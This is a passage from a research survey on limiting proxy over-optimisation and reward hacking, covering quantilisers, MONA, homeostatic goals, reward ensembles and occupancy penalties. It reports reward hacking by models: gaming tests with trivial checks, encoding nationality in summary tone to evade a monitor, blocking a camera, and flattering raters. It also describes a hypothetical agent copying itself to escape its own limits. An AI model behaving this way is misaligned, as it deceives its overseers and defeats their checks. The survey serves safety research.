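Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the direction of the proxy's errors matters too. The quantiliser has the best guarantee if the proxy can underrate an action by only a limited amount. Without that limit, large errors in opposite directions can cancel out under the base distribution. If the proxy overrates half of a person's usual actions by 10 units and underrates the other half by 10, its average error is zero, but the actions in the top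 half of its ranking may all be overrated. When errors in both directions are unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also compared quantilisers with imitators and maximisers in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three. The robot, for example, was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers achieved more true reward than the maximisers in every task. They did substantially better than the imitators only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the distributions in the proofs.

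### Many small choices

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual moves in a row, and a person makes each one 10% of the time. The person would make all three with probability 1 in 1,000. If each move has the highest proxy score at its step, a quantiliser that applies q = 0.1 at every step makes all three with certainty. Over T steps, the limit on harm grows to (1/q)ᵀ, which is 10 billion for ten steps at q = 0.1.

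A designer could keep the overall factor at 10 by dividing it between the steps. With ten steps, the quantiliser would have to choose from the top 79% of actions at each one, which is very light optimisation. The quantiliser could instead choose once among complete plans, but the designer would then need a base distribution over those plans.

The problem is smaller if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. The harms then add up, so the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind to generalise quantilisation to decisions with many linked steps, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. Such an assumption doesn't cover harm that builds up through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own.

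### Why a threshold is not enough

In the example above, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the same 100 plans as the quantiliser with q = 0.1. If it picked among them at random, its expected harm would also be the same. But a satisficer does not have to choose at random. If its search found the top plan first, it would accept that plan, and the harm would be 5. The quantiliser limits expected harm by choosing plans in proportion to how often people choose them, which a threshold does not require.

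A fixed threshold can also be set so high that only the harmful plan qualifies, as happens at 0.999. A quantiliser instead keeps a fixed share of the base probability, whatever the scores are.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, but MIRI points out that handing over control to a maximiser may satisfy a threshold without being a good way to quantilise. If people would hardly ever do this, it has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and a quantiliser can multiply that probability by at most 1/q.

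### Looking one step ahead

Some harmful strategies bring reward only after several steps, so designers can weaken the incentive for them by shortening the period over which rewards count in training. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, agents that gave less weight to later rewards over-optimised less, although the correlation was only 0.07.

A short-sighted agent would normally be bad at planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, get around this by having an overseer judge how useful each step is likely to be later:

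ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards from later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

An agent trained with MONA can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it. Training does not reward a step for making later rewards easier to get, so it gives the agent no incentive to prepare an exploit several steps in advance.

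Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

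In the second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalty by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as worrying. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

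The third task was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. The task ended once a camera detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so they could push both boxes in and collect two rewards, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

These results are good evidence that shortening the horizon removes one kind of reward hacking, even when the overseer cannot detect it. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three tasks to produce multi-step exploits.

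MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each expected test and returns the right answer. An agent also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer. For MONA to work, approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made from each loan summary, the trained model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned.

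Agents that rely on their overseers' approval may miss good strategies that the overseers do not understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move.

For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, but warned that training a capable system against a monitor may teach it to avoid detection. They made that assessment before models from several companies broke into real computer systems in 2026. Those incidents weaken the case for waiting, but it is unclear whether MONA would have prevented them, since Anthropic found no sign that its training had directly rewarded the behaviour.

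### A limit for general-purpose systems

Maier and colleagues go further and call for a limit on the optimisation of all general-purpose AI, because they think that passing the unknown breaking point could cause an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, the performance lost to a limit matters little compared with keeping control. They suggest either ending training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting a model's capacity so that it cannot optimise beyond a certain level.

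Both suggestions are hard to apply when the breaking point is unknown, because nobody can tell whether a given margin is wide enough. A margin that is certain to be safe may give up much of the benefit, as the stopping rule did in Karwowski and colleagues' cliff environments. It is also unclear whether restricting capacity helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger language model reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, and larger reward models made over-optimisation less severe. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law implies that some useful level of optimisation exists, but provides no way to find it.

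Maier and colleagues also do not say who would enforce the limit. The developer of a single system can set β, q or the number of draws, and can relax them later. A developer who limits optimisation while competitors do not may end up with a weaker product, so an industry-wide limit would probably need a regulator or a binding agreement between companies.

An enforcer would first have to decide whether to measure training steps, KL divergence or the number of answers sampled. These measures are not interchangeable, and Gao and colleagues found that equal KL divergence meant very different amounts of optimisation under different methods. A limit on training would also miss much of the optimisation that happens afterwards. A customer can generate a thousand answers and keep the one that scores highest, or run a program that rewrites a prompt until the result passes an automatic check. To cover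 those cases, the limit would have to apply to a model's users as well as the company that trained it.

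## Safeguards that change the goal

Limits on optimisation do not change the goal, so the original failure returns if someone relaxes them. Designers can instead change the goal itself. Some proposals set a level of achievement that counts as enough. Others lower the score where the proxy may be wrong, penalise side effects, or replace the proxy as the world changes.

### Goals that reach "enough"

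Suppose a program divides 10 tanks of water between two fields, giving x tanks to the first and y to the second. Water is worth 10% more on the first field. The designer could score the result in three ways:

linear score = 1.1x + y

logarithmic score = 1.1 ln x + ln y

homeostatic score = −1.1(x − 4)² − (y − 4)²

The linear score gives every tank on a field equal value. The logarithmic score is an example of concave utility, in which each further tank is worth less than the last. The homeostatic score sets each field's need at exactly 4 tanks and subtracts points for both drought and flooding.

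| First field | Second field | Linear | Logarithmic | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11.0 | minus infinity | −55.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.9 | 2.42 | −36.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 3.38 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 2.91 | 0 |

Moving a tank from the second field to the first always adds 0.1 to the linear score, so the program continues until the second field is dry. With the logarithmic score, when the fields have x and y tanks, moving a little water from the second to the first gains about 1.1/x per tank and loses about 1/y. The gain and loss are equal at 5.24 and 4.76 tanks, so the program stops there. If the designer's 10% was a mistake, it moves the logarithmic program only about a quarter of a tank from an even split, but it makes the linear program leave the second field with no water.

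The homeostatic program uses 8 tanks and leaves 2. The other two programs would use any amount of water, because neither score has a satiation point. The unused water can protect things the designer forgot. For example, a third field missing from the score gets nothing from the linear or logarithmic program, but somebody could water it with the 2 tanks that the homeostatic program leaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that missing features fall to their floors doesn't apply to the homeostatic program, because the proof assumes that the proxy always rises with the features it includes. The protection disappears if water is scarce, since the homeostatic program would use every tank if only 6 were available.

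Developers of language models use concave scores too. Wang and colleagues describe methods that apply log(1/(1 + e^−r)) to each reward r before adding the rewards together. This function levels off when r is high but keeps falling as r gets lower. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0.5. The first answer has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1.5. After the transformation the totals are −1.36 and −0.79, so the second answer ranks higher.

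### Several needs at once

Pihlakas wants AI systems to have many homeostatic goals, as animals do, and suggests a reward of the form

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. With equal weights, one need that is 10 units off target loses 100 points, while ten needs that are each 1 unit off lose only 10 between them. The agent therefore gains most by attending to its worst shortfall or excess. Once every need is on target, it has no reason to do anything more. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept interruptions and new targets more readily, because less depends on any one goal. For things like money, which people can usefully store up, he recommends concave utility instead. He applies the same principle to safety checks, since an agent with an unlimited appetite for certainty might use up everything to confirm that it had done no harm.

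A critic replied with a variation on the recounting paperclip machine. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It won't personally build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its code there without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Giving the agent other needs doesn't obviously help, because it can attend to them while the copy works.

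The squared penalty can make this worse, because a homeostatic goal limits what the agent can gain but can still leave it with a lot to lose. If thieves took all 100 paperclips, the penalty would be 100², or 10,000 points, so even a 1% chance of theft means an average penalty of 100 points. With equal weights, the agent would gain from building a fortress that removed the risk, even if this pushed another need 9 units off target, which would add a penalty of only 81 points.

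Pihlakas answers that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The agent remains responsible for what its copy does, and a well-designed copy would respect all of the agent's needs. He adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the agent has no reason to guard them forever. A designer could sensibly impose these requirements, but they don't follow from giving the agent several targets. The agent avoids the fortress only if having the copy build it would leave one of the agent's listed needs less well met.

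An agent can fail to learn the right behaviour even when the goal rewards it. The language models in *BioBlue* and Metoyer's trained agents both failed at homeostatic goals, although better behaviour would have scored higher.

### Asking several reward models

Pessimistic scoring keeps the proxy but lowers its score wherever it might be wrong. Training several reward models and seeing where they disagree is one way to find those places. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where a larger λ penalises disagreement more.

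| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Showy | 3, 3, 1, 0, −1 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.08 |

In this invented example, two models overrate the showy answer, which is enough to give it the best mean score. Both cautious rules select the plain answer instead.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold model stood in for people. In one version, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

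Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With only one reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and performance suffered significantly.

### Mistakes that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

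Ensembles worked better when their members came from different original models than when they shared one. On a summarising task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. Ensembles with a shared origin raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles with different origins raised it to 90%. The cautious rules for combining scores did not have the clear advantage that Coste and colleagues had found. Taking the plain mean of the members' scores was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives.

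Reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models still exploited weaknesses that all the members shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people preferred these no more often than they rejected them. After training, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers.

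A small calculation shows why adding members doesn't help. Write each member's score as

score = true value + shared error + individual error.

If the individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.45 for five members and 0.10 for a hundred. The shared error stays the same size. It moves all the scores together, so it doesn't add to their variance, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for its biased average reward.

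Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty about answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Neth points out that the proxies in any set may all leave out a feature that matters if nobody can measure it.

### How pessimistic to be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining scores are closely related. They imagine an adversary who may replace the estimated distribution of rewards with a worse one but pays a KL cost for changing it. The resulting score is

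−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each member's score and β sets the adversary's cost. If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste and colleagues' third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For the showy answer, the formula gives 1.07 when β is 10, 0.18 when β is 1, and −0.84 when β is 0.1. The variance rule can be badly wrong when β is low. At 0.1 it gives −11.6, although no member scored the answer below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. Their result is theoretical and doesn't show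 which setting works best in practice.

Training many large reward models also takes a lot of memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes a method of estimating uncertainty that can be added to an existing reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by lowering the score of each answer that looks unlike the model's typical output. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those of the starting model's answers, and shows that this is also a form of pessimism.

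Penalties based on distance can catch an exploit that every member of an ensemble overrates, as long as the exploit looks unusual. They miss errors on familiar kinds of answer. For example, if the people who compare answers like flattery, a reward model can overrate flattering answers with high confidence, even when it has plenty of data on them.

Other recent work tries to address unreliable preferences directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards where the reward model or people's preferences are uncertain. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, split each reward into a small number of factors so that they can suppress misleading ones, such as length and style. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. The method targets a kind of error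 that the models in an ensemble share, but someone or something still has to identify which factors are misleading.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent should not take its reward function literally. The agent assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. It then infers which true rewards would make that choice likely, and takes all of them into account when it plans.

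Suppose a designer writes a proxy reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. The test maps contain no lava, so the proxy would work equally well on them whatever lava's true value. The proxy's value of 0 for lava is therefore no evidence of that true value. A robot that takes the proxy literally and later comes across lava would walk over it to save time.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the short cut over the lava saves 2 points, and the true value of crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes the short cut. A robot that plans for the worst case values the short cut at −8 and goes round. Hahami and colleagues find that uncertainty can even make an agent bolder. If they treat reward as evidence of which outputs are good, as Korbak and Perez do, a normally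 distributed reward counts as its mean plus its variance divided by 2β.

The cautious robot also avoids new things that are harmless or useful. The method assumes good behaviour in the original situations, so it offers little protection where the designer was wrong about them. The robot must also be able to represent lava as different from grass. If its sensors report both as "ground", it has no reason to be uncertain about the lava.

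### Penalties for side effects

If a proxy leaves out a feature that matters, the designer could constrain the optimiser to keep it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in an ideal case, where all the missing features stay fixed and the proxy scores the remaining ones correctly. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. In Neth's example, when happiness and beauty both start at 3, holding beauty there lets happiness rise only to 3.58, but true value ends at 6.58 instead of 4.25.

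The difficulty is that the designer may not know what is missing. Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, tries to get round this by measuring an agent's effect on what it could achieve. The agent has a main reward and N auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. Let Qᵢ be how well it could do at auxiliary goal i after a given action. Then

penalised reward = reward − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

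Suppose a robot gains 1 point by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. One of its four auxiliary goals depends on the vase, and breaking it lowers Q for that goal from 0.8 to 0. With λ at 10, the penalty is 10/4 × 0.8, or 2 points, so the robot goes round the vase. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals could discourage this kind of damage.

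The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that gathered money and computing power would become better at many auxiliary goals, so it would be penalised for the behaviour that Omohundro predicts. But the formula also penalises useful changes, and a strong penalty may leave the agent doing nothing. Harms that don't change the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals carry no penalty. For example, the robot could insult everyone in the house without being penalised, unless an auxiliary goal depended on their goodwill.

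### Staying in familiar situations

Most proxies look reasonable because they match the true objective in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a trusted starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the starting policy did.

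Some safeguards limit how far the new policy can move from the starting one by comparing their occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty for language models compares only the choice of action in a given situation. The difference matters when small changes build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities but can push a patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

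They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, the average under the new policy of

(new frequency ÷ old frequency) − 1.

The χ² divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence when rare situations become common. Suppose the starting policy spends 1% of its time in some situation. If a new policy spends 10% of its time there, the KL divergence is 0.14 and the χ² divergence is 0.82. At 50%, they are 1.61 and 24.3.

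The main theorem measures gains in true and proxy reward in standard deviations under the starting policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, if r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375 when χ² is 1. If the policy needed a χ² of 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower limit would be −0.375, and the theorem would no longer rule out harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and cars trained without a penalty blocked a slip road so that the motorway flowed faster. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) from five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

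| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

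The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all five environments. In the glucose task, it achieved about 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, because the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions and staying near the starting policy can't supply that information. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, occupancy and action penalties are the same, so the occupancy penalty's small gain over the KL penalty comes from using χ² divergence instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

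These results make all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because each uses whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the χ² occupancy penalty also did well over a wide range of strengths. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires an estimate of the correlation r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy. Neither the definition nor the penalty helps if the starting policy is already doing harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

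### Changing the proxy along the way

An optimiser can reach the best state using a proxy that includes only two features, if the designer keeps changing which two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their scheme on sensitivity, which is the true value gained from slightly increasing a feature, divided by the resources the increase uses. At each stage, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive features. The optimiser moves resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive and leaves the other features unchanged.

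In the recommender system, raising a feature a little takes fewer resources the lower the feature is, so the lowest feature is the most sensitive. Suppose the system starts with high revenue and low well-being.

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18.00 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
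| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.00 |

Three proxies are enough to reach the best state, whereas a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement would end at 14.1.

The first step depends on well-being, the hardest feature to measure. Neth objects more generally that the scheme requires someone to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each contributes to true value. If people could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The optimiser must also hold the other features constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure them.

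Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a version that doesn't hold anything constant. The proxy includes as many of the most sensitive features as the designer can handle, and the optimiser may sacrifice features outside the proxy only to improve those in it. True value then rises for a while, and the designer must update the proxy before the rise ends. The optimiser has to change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and must not interfere with the updates. If it might instead waste resources by destroying a lot of one feature for a tiny gain in another, only switching it off at once is safe in the worst case.

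Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure, and the objection mainly rules out a guarantee that it will. For example, an occasional survey of users may be too slow and expensive to use as a training reward, but it could still show that well-being has dropped and needs to be included in the next proxy.

Developers of language models do something similar when they retrain the reward model on new comparisons in rounds, which reduces over-optimisation but does not end it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable, since the model did not inherit exploits learned in the previous round, but it also left the model less freedom to improve.

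New comparisons correct the reward model only where the people or models making them can see the fault. Wang and colleagues warn that when a language model and its evaluator adapt to each other without outside information, they can end up with the same blind spots. Some developers let one model both write and judge the answers. In one such system, the model's judgements often failed to produce a reliable evaluator unless they were combined with human preferences. Developers can instead train the evaluator against the language model's latest exploits. This makes those exploits harder to repeat, but if the human raters still prefer flattery, each new round of comparisons will train the evaluator to reward it.
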